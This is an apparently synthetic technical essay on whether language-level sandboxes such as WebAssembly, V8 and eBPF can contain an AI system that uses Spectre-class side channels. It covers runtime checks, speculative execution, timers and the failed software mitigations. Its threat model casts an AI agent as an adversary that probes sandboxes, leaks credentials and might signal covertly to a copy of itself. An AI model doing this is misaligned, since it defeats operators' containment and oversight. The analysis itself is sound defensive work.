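# Whether language-level sandboxes hold against capable AI systems that use side channels

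## What a language-level sandbox promises, and three ways it can fail

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that the computer's owner does not trust. The most familiar example is in web browsers, which run the JavaScript programs that come with web pages without letting them open the user's files. A language-level sandbox confines such code by the rules of a language, compiler or interpreter, instead of giving it its own process or machine. A process is a running program with its own address space, the set of memory addresses it may use. Code from several parties who distrust one another can run in one process, separated only by those rules. Engineers call this in-process isolation. It saves memory and start-up time, which is why browsers and cloud platforms have relied on it.

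In 2018 researchers published Spectre, a family of attacks in which sandboxed code reads other parties' data without breaking any rule of the language. AI systems now write and run their own code, often inside sandboxes. How well a language-level sandbox can contain a capable system that uses such leaks depends first on what the sandbox promises.

### How a runtime confines code

A runtime, the software that loads and runs a program, can confine the program largely without hardware help. To do so, it must control which memory the program can address, what type of value each operation receives, and which outside functions the program can call. One example is WebAssembly, a compact instruction format that browsers and cloud services run.

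In a language such as C, a pointer is a memory address, and a program can do arithmetic on it to make it point at something else. WebAssembly has no such pointers. When C is compiled to WebAssembly, each pointer becomes an offset within linear memory, a block of bytes that belongs to the program (a "module"). An access beyond the end of the block triggers a trap, which stops the program. The *Security* page of Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, lists the other rules. Return addresses are kept in memory that only the runtime can reach, so a module cannot overwrite them. Every jump and call goes to a known destination of the right type. A module also starts with no access to the operating system and can call only the functions that the host gives it, so it cannot open files unless the host provides a function for that.

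The compiler has to enforce these rules in the machine code it produces. Lecture notes from MIT describe adding checks wherever an instruction might touch something outside the module and ensuring that no jump can bypass a check. Wasmtime's default settings skip many of the explicit checks on linear memory and let the processor's memory protection catch stray accesses, so this boundary depends partly on hardware. The sandbox also protects only what is outside the module. According to WebAssembly's *Security* page, the runtime checks the bounds of the memory region as a whole, so a buggy module can still overwrite its own data.

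JavaScript programs have no pointers either. They work with objects, and the engine checks types and array positions at run time. V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser, can host several isolates, which are separate JavaScript environments that can share a process. Much of V8's speed comes from its JIT compiler, which turns code into machine instructions while the program runs. The compiler removes checks that its analysis finds redundant, so the sandbox's safety depends on that analysis being correct.

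Java's designers added a finer system of permissions. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) divides the Java sandbox into three parts. A verifier inspects the compiled code for forged pointers and attempts to bypass array bounds. A class loader keeps programs from replacing trusted libraries. A security manager decided, call by call, whether code could read a file or open a network connection. Java 24 permanently disabled the security manager. The proposal for that change, *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), counts more than 1,000 library methods that had to check permissions for a feature that was off by default and that almost nobody used. The proposal's reasons are disuse and upkeep, so the decision is weak evidence about how well the security manager resisted attack. But it advises anyone who still wants to sandbox Java to use containers, hypervisors and operating-system features,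 all of which lie outside the language.

eBPF is the boldest of the four examples, because it runs users' programs inside the Linux kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. Here most of the checking happens before the program starts. A component called the verifier first examines the program's structure and then, as the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page sets out, simulates each instruction along the possible paths, recording what type of value every register holds and what range it can lie in. If a program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records a minimum of 9 on the branch where the test succeeds. Adding two valid pointers gives a value that the program may no longer use as a pointer. By the summary in *Keel* (2026), a paper on checking such proofs, the verifier establishes that the program is memory safe, has bounded control flow and terminates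 on every input. The method is approximate and rejects some safe programs. An accepted program then goes through a JIT compiler and may call only the kernel functions open to its type, as Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, describe. They consider eBPF a mature and safe environment. Ubuntu nonetheless switched it off by default for unprivileged users on several releases, according to a notice cited in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025).

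### The ladder of boundaries

Engineers who want more protection than the language's rules provide can add another boundary beneath them. They can start by running each program in a separate process. The processor's memory hardware then keeps each program out of the others' address spaces, but all the programs still send their requests, known as system calls, to the same kernel. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system and restricted rights but shares the host's kernel. NIST (2017), the US standards institute, classes containers as a form of operating-system virtualization. Filters can limit which system calls a container may make, but the host's kernel still handles the calls they allow. gVisor's developers describe a workload behind such filters as "only one system call away from host compromise".

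gVisor itself is a user-space kernel: it plays the kernel's part for the confined code while running as an ordinary application on the host. When a confined program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in a table of its own, and the host's kernel never receives the call. Some requests do lead gVisor to make system calls on its own account, from a short permitted list.

A virtual machine goes further and gives the code a complete kernel on simulated hardware, controlled by a program called a hypervisor. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices. *Firecracker*, the microVM system from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses Linux's built-in support for virtualization but replaces QEMU, a general-purpose emulator with more than 1.4 million lines of code. According to AWS, Firecracker leaves out graphics, accelerators, direct access to hardware and most older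 devices.

| Boundary | What separates neighbours | What neighbours still share |
|---|---|---|
| Language-level sandbox | Checks by the verifier, compiler or runtime | Address space, kernel, processor |
| Process | Separate address spaces | Kernel, processor, often files and network |
| Container | Separate address spaces, restricted views and rights | Kernel, processor |
| User-space kernel | A second kernel that answers system calls | A narrow part of the host's kernel, processor |
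| MicroVM | A guest kernel on simulated hardware | Hypervisor, host's kernel, processor |
| Separate machine | Separate processor and memory | Network and management systems |

Neighbours share less software in each successive row of the table. They share a processor in every row except the last, and usually the memory chips as well. The options lower in the table generally cost more to run.

### Escapes, side channels and covert channels

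People use "breaking out" of a sandbox to describe quite different events. In the strict sense, code escapes when it becomes able to act outside the sandbox by writing to the host's memory, running commands on the host or opening its files. The usual cause is a software bug.

Such bugs are common in language runtimes, and some are hard to prevent. *The V8 Sandbox*, by V8's developers, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in the wild from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of the vulnerabilities were in V8. The typical fault was a wrong inference by the JIT compiler. For example, the compiler concludes that an array cannot change length during some operation and drops the bounds check, although a function supplied by the web page can shorten the array. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language would not prevent this, because the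 error is in the machine code that the compiler produces.

More recently, in April 2026, Wasmtime's maintainers fixed 12 security flaws at once, 11 of which they had found with tools built on large language models. *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) explains that two of the flaws were critical and allowed a sandbox escape. One of these two was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified by checking a mathematical model of it. The maintainers had changed the compiler without updating the model. When they updated the model, the verification flagged the bug.

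Even a sound verifier would not make eBPF secure by itself. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) draws on kernel fixes, automated test reports and public vulnerability records, and traces the largest share of failures to the runtime stage, where verified programs interact with real kernel objects and functions. The verifier and the JIT compiler accounted for fewer. These counts partly reflect what testing tools cover, since Chen and colleagues also found that one leading tool explores the other stages only narrowly. Still, the functions a host exposes to sandboxed programs are part of the sandbox's boundary, and a flaw in one of them can undo the verifier's guarantees.

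A side channel is an unintended effect, such as timing, from which an observer can infer secret data. The language's rules restrict which addresses a program may use and which functions it may call, but not how long an instruction takes or what it leaves in the processor's caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. A Spectre-class attack infers secrets from the traces of speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before establishing that the program needs them. The attacking code triggers no trap and corrupts nothing. The attack reveals secrets but gives the code no additional power to act on the host.

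V8's developers build this distinction into their design. The V8 Sandbox, an extra layer around the memory that holds JavaScript objects, replaces addresses with offsets and table entries so that a bug in the engine cannot spread to the rest of the process. The developers assume in its readme that an attacker can already read memory outside the sandbox, for example through hardware side channels, and they count only writes outside it as violations. Terms used elsewhere can mislead on this point. *Okapi* (Schmitz, Jauch and colleagues, 2023) uses "breakout attack" for an attack in which speculative execution reads past the sandbox's boundary, although this is a read, not an escape. In a "poisoning attack", the attacker instead tricks the victim's own code into leaking its memory.

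A sandbox can also leak data without a side channel. Two of the minor Wasmtime flaws did so through ordinary software bugs, which a patch fixed. But most sandbox software cannot close side channels in hardware. gVisor's *Security Model* page warns that any code on a machine may be able to exploit them, whether it runs natively, in a sandbox or in a virtual machine. gVisor leaves the defence to the host's kernel and the hardware.

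A covert channel is an unintended effect that two cooperating parties use to send messages. The sender already holds the secret and wants to get it past the security controls, for example by keeping the processor busy for a 1 and idle for a 0 while the receiver times its own work. In the older literature on military systems, the sender was typically a Trojan horse, a program that a malicious user had planted among people with higher clearance. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* treats the channel as a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, so there may be no bug to fix. The same cache can serve as a covert channel if the party whose secret leaks is taking part, or as a side channel if it is not.

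### When a read helps an escape

Reading can still be the first step in an escape. In the simplest case, the process that hosts the sandbox also holds a password or an access key, and sandboxed code that reads it can use it to log in to another service and act there with the host's rights. This can happen even if the sandbox blocks every forbidden write, because the login is valid.

Unauthorised reads also help an attacker who has already found a software bug, because many defences depend on a value that the attacker must not know. One is memory tagging, in which the processor compares a small label on each pointer with a label on the memory it points to. V8's developers rejected it for their engine partly because JavaScript code can easily exploit side channels that would reveal the labels. Linux treats kernel addresses as secrets for a similar reason, and the eBPF verifier's stricter mode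 rejects pointer arithmetic so that the addresses do not leak to unprivileged users. gVisor's developers say that an attacker who can access privileged kernel data can often go on to gain full access to the system.

The damage a read can do therefore depends on what the process holds. A process with one customer's data and no keys gives an attacker little to use in a further attack. But if the process serves a thousand customers and stores their credentials, an attacker who can read those credentials may soon be able to use them to escape.

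### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else wrote. Protection systems of the time could already stop the service from accessing files it had no right to. Lampson wanted a stronger guarantee, that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data" to the program's owner.

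Lampson then listed ways a service could leak information anyway. It might write to a file that its owner can read, or encode a few bits in the bill. It might open and close files in a pattern, so that another program could read the message by checking whether a file was locked. Most subtly, it could vary how much it computed and how often it used the disk, and a program running alongside could detect the change in the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". Covert channels are noisy, but encodings from information theory can get a message through reliably however small the effect is, as long as it is not zero.

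Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop all of this. Lampson thought that rule quite impractical, since even the operating system's routine sharing of the processor counts as a call. The alternative was to let the customer specify everything an observer could see, and to have the system enforce it by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity. Where this was too inefficient, a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a cap on the channel's capacity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded that systems can close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones would slow them unreasonably. To hide timing completely, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity.

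The counterpart of Lampson's cap for side channels is the leak rate, the amount of secret data a channel yields per unit of time. A low rate protects large files far better than it protects short secrets. At one bit per second, a gigabyte would take more than two centuries to leak, but a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes.

### The assumed adversary

The adversary in the rest of this discussion is an AI system that writes and runs its own code inside the sandbox, whereas Lampson's service was a fixed program whose author waited outside. The AI system can try many times and knows the published literature on sandboxes and side channels. It starts with only the rights the host has granted. This setting is now ordinary. gVisor's developers, for example, market their product as *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, intended partly for the short pieces of code that AI agents run as they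 work.

Browser designers have always had to expect hostile code, but an AI system can be a more persistent attacker. Persistence helps because side-channel measurements are noisy, and repeating them averages out the noise. An AI system can also revise its code after each failure, whereas someone writing a malicious web page has to guess in advance what the visitor's machine will be like.

The Wasmtime work gives some support for assuming this much skill, at least with software bugs. The maintainers' tool had several AI agents analyse the source code and confirm each suspected flaw by reproducing it. The search found all 11 flaws within two weeks and no more in a third. But experts chose the targets and guided the search, and the agents worked from outside the sandbox with access to the source code. Skill at finding software bugs also does not establish skill at measuring a processor's caches.

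A covert channel needs a sender and a receiver that cooperate, and two copies of the same model may be able to fill these roles. If an operator runs them in neighbouring sandboxes, each copy could in principle work out which signal the other would choose, without any earlier agreement. Preventing them from communicating is then Lampson's confinement problem in its original form.

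## How speculative execution reads past a sandbox's checks

On 3 January 2018 Google's security research team Project Zero and several other groups disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two related ways for a program to read memory it has no right to read. Project Zero had told Intel, AMD and ARM about the problem seven months earlier, according to the team's account (Horn, 2018). Both attacks exploit work that a fast processor does ahead of time. Spectre is the more serious threat to language-level sandboxes because it works even when every check in the sandbox is correct.

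### A correct check that still leaks

Fetching a value from main memory can take a processor several hundred clock cycles. The program's next step often depends on that value, and a processor that waited for it would lose much of its speed. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that the processor instead predicts which way the program will go, usually from what happened on earlier occasions. It saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path. When the value arrives, the processor checks the prediction. If the prediction was right, it keeps the results and has gained time. If not, it restores the saved registers and takes the other path, having lost about as much time as if it had waited. Engineers had assumed that wrong predictions were harmless, since the program ends up with the same results either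 way.

A bounds check is one place where a processor has to predict. Suppose a sandboxed program asks for item 5,000 in a list of 100. The runtime's check will refuse the request, but the program's earlier requests were all valid, so the processor predicts that this one will be too. If the list's length has to come from main memory, the processor runs ahead before the check is complete. It fetches whatever lies where item 5,000 would be, which may be part of another customer's password. It then runs the next instruction, which uses the fetched value to choose which of several other memory locations to load. When the length arrives, the processor detects the wrong prediction and discards the work. The program gets the refusal that the language's rules require and never receives the forbidden value.

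However, when the processor undoes the speculative work, it restores the registers but leaves the caches as they are, so the data from the last location it loaded is still cached. Reading from a cache is faster than reading from main memory, so the program can time reads of locations it is allowed to use to work out which one the processor loaded, and from that the secret value.

Timing attacks were already familiar in 2018, but they had revealed only computations that a program actually carried out. They mainly worried people who wrote encryption software, who could harden the few routines that handled keys. A Spectre-class attack reveals the results of computations that should never have happened. It can therefore reach data that no program is using, such as a password left in memory for hours.

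The attack needs a suitable sequence of instructions in a program that can reach the secret. Horn explains that the attacker must either find that sequence in existing code or get an interpreter or JIT compiler to produce it. Project Zero had not found a usable example in existing code, so it turned to eBPF. An ordinary user's eBPF program passed the kernel's verifier and then read kernel memory at about 2,000 bytes per second on an Intel server processor. On that machine, the attack worked whether the kernel compiled or interpreted the program, so running without a JIT compiler does not by itself prevent the leak. On one of the AMD processors, it worked only with the JIT compiler on.

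Kocher and colleagues obtained a similar result in a browser, where their JavaScript program read private memory from the Chrome process running it. To attack a separate program, they had to search its compiled code and the system's shared libraries for instructions they could misuse. An attacker inside a language-level sandbox doesn't need to do that search, because the attacker writes the code and the runtime adds the checks whose outcome the processor will mispredict.

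### Why Meltdown is the smaller problem here

Meltdown also leaves a trace of discarded work in the cache, but it defeats a different kind of check. Operating systems at the time kept the kernel's memory inside every process's address space, marked for the kernel's use only. When an ordinary program tries to read this memory, the processor raises a fault and stops the program. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that many Intel processors briefly kept working with the forbidden value before the fault took effect. The researchers used this flaw to read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. On Linux and OS X, that memory included all of the machine's physical memory, and so the data of every other program.

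Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses*, distinguish Spectre, which gets around rules that software defines, such as bounds checks, from Meltdown, which gets around rules that the hardware is supposed to enforce. Manufacturers can fix Meltdown by designing the processor to pass on a dummy value in place of the forbidden one. AMD's processors already did this, and Intel's later ones do too. Existing machines got a software patch, KAISER, which blocks Meltdown but has no effect on Spectre. Canella and colleagues also found two more flaws of the Meltdown type, so a processor with the original fix may still have others.

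Hardware fixes of this kind do not help when several customers' programs share a process. The processor treats all the memory in a process as belonging to one program, and only the runtime's checks keep the customers apart. A Spectre-class attack inside the process reads only memory that the process is allowed to read, so it causes no fault for the processor to handle better, and even a processor immune to Meltdown would leak. According to Canella and colleagues, preventing Spectre takes coordinated changes to hardware and software, because the leak is a by-product of predictions that make the processor fast.

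The developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, pointed out in 2018 that a web page must get past the JavaScript engine's own checks, for example by using Spectre, before it can start a Meltdown attack. Those checks are nearly all branches, points where the program takes one path or another depending on a test. Since an attacker can influence how the processor predicts a branch, the developers concluded that branches alone could no longer enforce the sandbox's rules.

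### The argument of *Spectre is here to stay*

For decades many computer scientists believed that a type-safe language could separate programs as well as hardware does. A type-safe language guarantees that a program never treats one kind of value as another, for instance a number as a memory address. Researchers built experimental operating systems in which all programs shared one address space and only the language kept them apart. McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, Google engineers who had spent a year attacking and defending V8, argue in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that this belief was wrong.

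McIlroy and colleagues begin by describing the same machine in two ways. The instruction set defines the architectural state, which consists of the contents of registers and memory and the program's current position. A real processor also has hidden, or microarchitectural, state, such as the contents of its caches and how it will predict the next branch. A relation R assigns an architectural state to each of the processor's observable states. Many hidden states can correspond to a single architectural state, so two different states μ₁ and μ₂ can have R(μ₁) = R(μ₂). A processor is correct under their definition if, whenever the architecture leads from one observable state to another, the processor also gets from a matching state to a matching state. The definition doesn't limit how many steps the processor takes.

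The leak arises from that freedom. A program may run faster from μ₁ than from μ₂, even though the architecture defines the two as the same. If the program can read a clock, it can measure the difference, then store and use the result like any other number. A proof of type safety concerns the architectural states that a program can reach. It can be sound and still not cover this leak, because the definitions it rests on leave out time.

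A coarse clock does not make the proof hold, because a program can repeat an operation until small timing differences add up to one the clock can measure. In one of the paper's examples, finding a value in the fastest cache saves nine clock cycles, about three nanoseconds, while a typical language's clock ticks once every thousand nanoseconds. McIlroy and colleagues argue that repetition can expose nearly every optimisation in a processor. An optimisation that stopped working after a fixed number of repetitions would hardly be worth building, and hiding all the time it saved would mean delaying the program by the same amount.

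The practical result is what the researchers call a universal read gadget, a procedure that the language accepts as well-typed and that returns the contents of any address in the process. They list eight common language features from which an attacker might build one, including array bounds checks, objects with different layouts, functions that take varying numbers of arguments, and the main loop of an interpreter. A language designer therefore cannot solve the problem by dropping one feature. The researchers wrote working attacks in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. The C++ version leaked over 1 kilobyte per second with 99.99% accuracy, and the JavaScript version leaked over 10 bytes per second with a low-resolution timer.

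The team tried restricting timers and modifying the compiler, but concluded that "speculative vulnerabilities on today's hardware defeat all language-enforced confidentiality". Chrome's developers stopped relying on the language to protect secrets from other code in the same process and put different sites in separate processes.

### How far the conclusion reaches

The word "all" is broader than the paper's central claim about the universal read gadget, which covers "most programming languages" that have a timer, running on "most of today's CPUs". The team supports that claim with attacks it built for a handful of runtimes and processors and with a general argument about optimisation, but does not formally prove it. Some of the attacks were weak. One that exploited wrong predictions about the order of memory operations had a potential rate of 2.5 kilobytes per second, but its reliability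 started at 0.01% and reached 20% at best. The claim would not cover a simple processor that never speculates, although McIlroy and colleagues note that essentially every high-performance processor does.

The claim is also only about confidentiality. A type-safe language still prevents a program from overwriting other programs' data, unless the runtime has an ordinary bug.

The theoretical part of the argument depends on current definitions of languages and processors, which people can change. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2020) shows one way. A contract specifies what a processor may reveal while it runs a program, including during wrong predictions. A sandboxed program must then keep to its own memory under the normal rules, and data outside the sandbox must not influence anything the contract allows the processor to reveal. If the program satisfies both conditions,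 the guarantee holds on every processor that keeps to the contract.

So a proof that covers Spectre is possible in principle, but few of the defences in use had one when Cauligi, Guarnieri and colleagues examined the field in *A Turning Point for Verified Spectre Sandboxing* (2022). They called most defences "best effort" strategies, and some existing ones failed their formal definition of a sound defence. Even with a proof, if the contract behind it omits a hidden component of the processor, the proof will not cover leaks through that component. McIlroy and colleagues had named the discovery of side channels as an open problem because manufacturers keep the inner workings of their processors secret. The 2019 conclusion is therefore best read as a judgement about existing languages on existing commercial processors, and the later evidence mostly supports that judgement.

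### Google's public demonstration in 2021

In March 2021, Google security engineers Röttger and Janc (2021) published a web page that demonstrated the attack in visitors' own browsers using only JavaScript. On Chrome 88 and an Intel Skylake processor, the page leaked 1 kilobyte per second from the browser's memory. The attack also worked without major changes on several other processors, including Apple's M1, which has a different instruction set and came out almost three years after Spectre's disclosure.

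Röttger and Janc also built other versions, and the leak rate depended heavily on the timer. The last two columns of the table follow from their rates, assuming that the data leaks steadily and without errors and that the attacker already knows where it is.

| Version | Timer | Leak rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but less stable | Precise to 5 microseconds | 8 kB/s | 4 milliseconds | About 35 hours |
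| Published | No high-precision timer needed | 1 kB/s | 32 milliseconds | About 12 days |
| Slow | 1 millisecond or worse | 60 B/s | About half a second | About 6 months |

With a timer at least 200 times coarser, the attack leaked data about 130 times more slowly. The versions differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the timer's effect. But even the slowest version would leak a key in less time than most people spend on a web page. This agrees with the 2019 argument that a coarse clock delays the attack without preventing it.

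The demonstration had limits that matter when judging the 2019 claim. It used the simplest form of Spectre, the mispredicted bounds check, which Röttger and Janc acknowledge software can repair. Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* that it could read only memory within range of a 32-bit index from its starting array, not every address in the process. Röttger and Janc themselves thought a criminal would have to modify it significantly before it was of any use.

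Schwarzl and colleagues list later attacks that read arbitrary addresses in Firefox, and others that obtained full 64-bit reads from JavaScript by making the processor mistake one type of object for another. Another attack, on a more recent version of V8, revealed the labels used in memory tagging, as V8's developers had expected. On Apple's M2 and M3 chips, researchers read sensitive data from Safari and Chrome by exploiting the processor's predictions about data rather than about branches. These chips came out after the 2019 paper, so newer hardware has not made its conclusion out of date.

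### What the attack cannot do, and what it needs

The attack can read memory but cannot change it. The processor discards the results of wrongly predicted instructions, including any attempted writes, and only the traces in its hidden state survive. V8's *A year with Spectre* (2019) compares this with ordinary bugs in V8, which can allow an attacker to write outside the permitted memory or run code of the attacker's choice. It calls both "impossible with Spectre". It also describes the engineering effort spent on Spectre as disproportionate to the danger, and says that V8's developers knew of no attacks outside research at that time.

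McIlroy and colleagues warn that building the attack takes detailed knowledge of the processor and the runtime. Other activity on the machine also disturbs the measurement, so the attacker may have to repeat it.

The attacker also needs a way to tell time. In McIlroy and colleagues' model, any clock works if it keeps a steady average rate and never drifts by more than a fixed amount. The clock can be outside the sandbox. Cloudflare Workers, a cloud service, freezes its local clocks while code runs, but Schwarzl and colleagues still leaked up to 12 bits per second there by using an external clock. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack. Exploitation would be much harder without a clock or any outside contact, but an AI agent that uses websites or other tools has outside contact by design.

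Finally, an attack that stays inside one process needs a secret somewhere in that process's address space. *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* (Reis, 2018) gives the example of a web page that contains a frame from another site. If the two share a process, the page might read the other site's cookies or passwords. In 2021, the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, advised website owners to assume that an attacker can read any data that enters a process running the attacker's code.

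Of these requirements, the presence of a secret is the easiest for an operator to control. The operator usually cannot change how the processor predicts and may not be able to remove every clock, but can decide which data and credentials to load into the process. V8's developers came to believe that the only effective defence was to move sensitive data out of the process.

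## Why repairs inside the language runtime fell short

Before V8's developers turned to separate processes, they tried to repair the engine itself. A Spectre-class attack has to get secret data into the processor's hidden state and then recover it, so in theory blocking either stage is enough to stop it. The developers knew of no way to block either stage completely, so they worked on both.

### Coarser clocks

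The quickest repairs limited how precisely a web page could measure time. Chrome's built-in timing function was precise to 5 microseconds. Chrome's developers reduced this to 100 microseconds and added random variation, which makes it harder to recover a finer reading. But academic researchers had already shown that a page could build a timer precise to nanoseconds from memory shared between its threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. The browser makers agreed to disable SharedArrayBuffer, the feature that provided this memory, even though websites could already use it. Chromium's developers disabled it in Chrome 63.

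The main downside of the browsers' timer restrictions was lost functionality for legitimate web pages, and the protection was weak because an attacker can get past a coarse clock by repetition. V8's team built test attacks with timing differences as large as 600 microseconds, six ticks of the new clock, and later found ways to enlarge the differences without a fixed limit. Aleph Security (2018), a research group, found in tests that the restrictions seriously slowed its attack but did not prevent it.

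A runtime can make only its own clocks less precise, so Schwarzl and colleagues could still use an external clock to time their attack on Cloudflare Workers.

### Masking

Masking works on the first stage, by keeping the processor from reading a secret after a wrong prediction. In the earlier example, a program asks for item 5,000 in a list of 100. The runtime can reserve room for 128 items, the next power of two, and keep only the lowest seven binary digits of any requested position, which turns item 5,000 into item 8. The bounds check still rejects the request, but if the processor runs ahead of the check, it reads only the program's own list. The mask is plain arithmetic, so it adds no branch for the processor to mispredict.

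O'Callahan noted in *Long-Term Consequences Of Spectre And Its Mitigations* (2018) that within two weeks of Spectre's disclosure, developers of both WebKit and the Linux kernel were proposing masking array indexes. But arrays are only one of the eight language features on McIlroy and colleagues' list. A JavaScript engine also checks the types and layouts of objects, and an attacker can exploit a wrong prediction about any of those checks.

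V8's developers therefore built a more general version. They reserved one of the processor's registers to record whether the code was running on a wrongly predicted path. After every read from memory, the compiler adds an instruction that combines the value read with this register. Normally the register leaves that value unchanged, but on a wrong path the register is zero and makes the value zero too, so the program has no secret to leave in the cache. The team extended the method to function calls and to the main loop of V8's interpreter. It slowed V8 by less than 20% on Octane, a set of JavaScript speed tests.

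Compiler developers also offered a repair for languages such as C and C++. Carruth's *Speculative Load Hardening* presents a technique for LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, to address variant 1 of Spectre, the mispredicted bounds check.

V8's register detects only wrongly predicted branches, but processors also make other predictions. In Spectre variant 4, the processor wrongly guesses that a read does not depend on an earlier, unfinished write. That guess involves no branch, so the register never becomes zero. V8's developers concluded that software could not feasibly repair variant 4, even after what they called "a heroic effort" by Apple's engineers on Apple's JIT compiler.

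Masking also protects a read only if the processor runs the masking instruction first. If a wrong prediction makes the processor jump past that instruction, the read is unprotected.

### Barriers and protected jumps

A speculation barrier is an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has finished earlier work. A barrier placed after a bounds check stops the processor from reading memory before the check is finished. Barriers are easier to reason about than masks, but each one loses the time that speculation would have saved.

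Indirect branches need a different repair from conditional branches, which have only two possible outcomes. An indirect branch can go anywhere because the program computes its destination while running, as it usually does for calls to functions chosen at run time. If an attacker influences the processor's prediction of that destination, the processor can briefly run instructions far from where the program was going. A retpoline replaces an indirect branch and holds any speculation in a harmless loop until the processor knows the real destination.

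V8's developers tested a barrier on every critical conditional branch together with retpolines for the indirect ones. The Octane benchmark ran two to three times slower, and they did not publish separate figures for the two repairs in that test. They chose the masking register instead, but kept retpolines for indirect calls in WebAssembly.

Using fewer barriers would slow programs less, but developers would have to identify every place where an attacker could exploit a wrong prediction. Retpolines protect indirect branches but not mispredicted bounds checks. Processors also predict the return addresses of functions, and *SpecIBT* (2026), a paper on verified protection against Spectre, describes this as one of the particularly powerful routes for an attack.

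### Why V8's developers stopped

By early 2019 the V8 team had judged a complete software repair infeasible, in part because of Variant 4 and the amount of engineering work required. The repairs had also become complicated enough that they might introduce new weaknesses.

The team also had trouble confirming that the repairs still worked. An ordinary test checks whether a program gives the right answer, and a program with a broken Spectre repair still does. The developers inserted the masking code very late in compilation because an optimising compiler might otherwise remove instructions that don't affect the result. Even so, later optimisations effectively undid important repairs at least once. Anyone who maintains such an engine would have to check the generated machine code after every significant change to the compiler.

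The repairs were still useful. Chrome 64 included them to protect platforms without site isolation. Other software also embeds V8, and V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* advised anyone running untrusted code to update to a version with the repairs.

The Linux kernel's history suggests that the difficulty was not limited to JavaScript. According to *SpecIBT*, many developers have spent years on the kernel's Spectre defences, yet attacks still sometimes succeed, including some that can read memory at any address. The paper attributes such failures to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions about the attacker.

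### Simpler languages: WebAssembly and eBPF

WebAssembly should be easier to protect than JavaScript because its main safety rule is that a program must stay within its block of memory. On 32-bit systems, V8's developers rounded the block up to a power of two and masked every position, as in the example above. On 64-bit systems, they relied on the processor's memory protection to catch stray accesses, so there was no bounds check to mispredict. Jumps were harder to protect. The team tried replacing a vulnerable kind of indirect branch with a series of simple tests, but this slowed some programs too much.

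Wasmtime's security page describes a similar but limited set of protections. The runtime guards the table lookups behind indirect calls and the jumps that choose among many cases. If an operator turns on explicit memory checks, it guards those too. Its maintainers call these measures basic and expect to add more.

*Swivel*, by Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2021), was a more ambitious attempt. Its compiler divides a WebAssembly program into straight-line blocks and makes each one safe however the processor reaches it. It aims to stop a program from reading outside its sandbox or making a neighbouring program leak data. *Swivel* presents one design for existing processors and another that uses security features in Intel's 11th-generation chips, each in two versions. The randomised versions make an attack unlikely to succeed and slowed a standard set of programs by less than 10.3%. The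 deterministic versions are meant to eliminate the attacks and slowed the programs by 3.3% to 240.2%. Even the largest slowdowns were far smaller than those from earlier defences based on barriers.

The wide range makes Swivel's slowdown hard to predict for a platform that runs whatever code its customers, or an AI system, may write. Its protection also depends on knowing which predictions the processor makes. One of the later attacks that Schwarzl and colleagues list used return-address prediction in WebAssembly to steal login tokens from applications in Firefox. That attack targeted a browser, not Swivel, but it shows that WebAssembly's simpler memory rules don't protect against Spectre by themselves.

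eBPF's developers could add protection at another point, because the kernel already examines each program before running it. The verifier originally considered only the paths that a program could really take. *VeriFence* (2024), which proposes lighter Spectre defences for eBPF, explains that after 2018 the kernel's developers extended the analysis to paths that the processor might follow by mistake. The verifier can now insert masks or barriers, or reject a program that would be unsafe on a mistaken path. Some of the cost therefore falls on users whose harmless programs the kernel refuses, which a measurement of running speed would miss.

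The developers designed these changes for mispredicted bounds checks and for variant 4. In both cases the processor is still running instructions from the program the verifier examined, but a mispredicted indirect branch can send it to a point outside every path the verifier analyzed.

### Branch Target Reuse

In September 2026 VUSec, the security research group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, disclosed an attack of this kind on JIT compilers. According to VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026), the attack is possible because a JIT compiler regularly discards machine code and writes new code, while the processor may keep predictions it made for the old code. The researchers examined three JIT compilers, and the results differed.

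| JIT compiler | Result | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| cBPF, in the Linux kernel | Two complete attacks that read arbitrary kernel memory on Intel processors | Clear the processor's branch predictions when new code reuses old code's memory |
| SpiderMonkey, in Firefox | A partial demonstration on Intel processors, with an estimated leak rate of tens of bytes per second | Give priority to site isolation |
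| GraalVM, Oracle's runtime for several languages | No successful leak, because the runtime's own activity erased the predictions too soon | Randomise where compiled code is placed |

cBPF is the older and simpler form of eBPF. Linux uses it for, among other things, the filters that limit which system calls a program may make, so the vulnerable compiler was part of a common sandboxing tool. The attack worked with all the enabled Spectre defences in place. VUSec also got past an optional hardening setting that is off by default.

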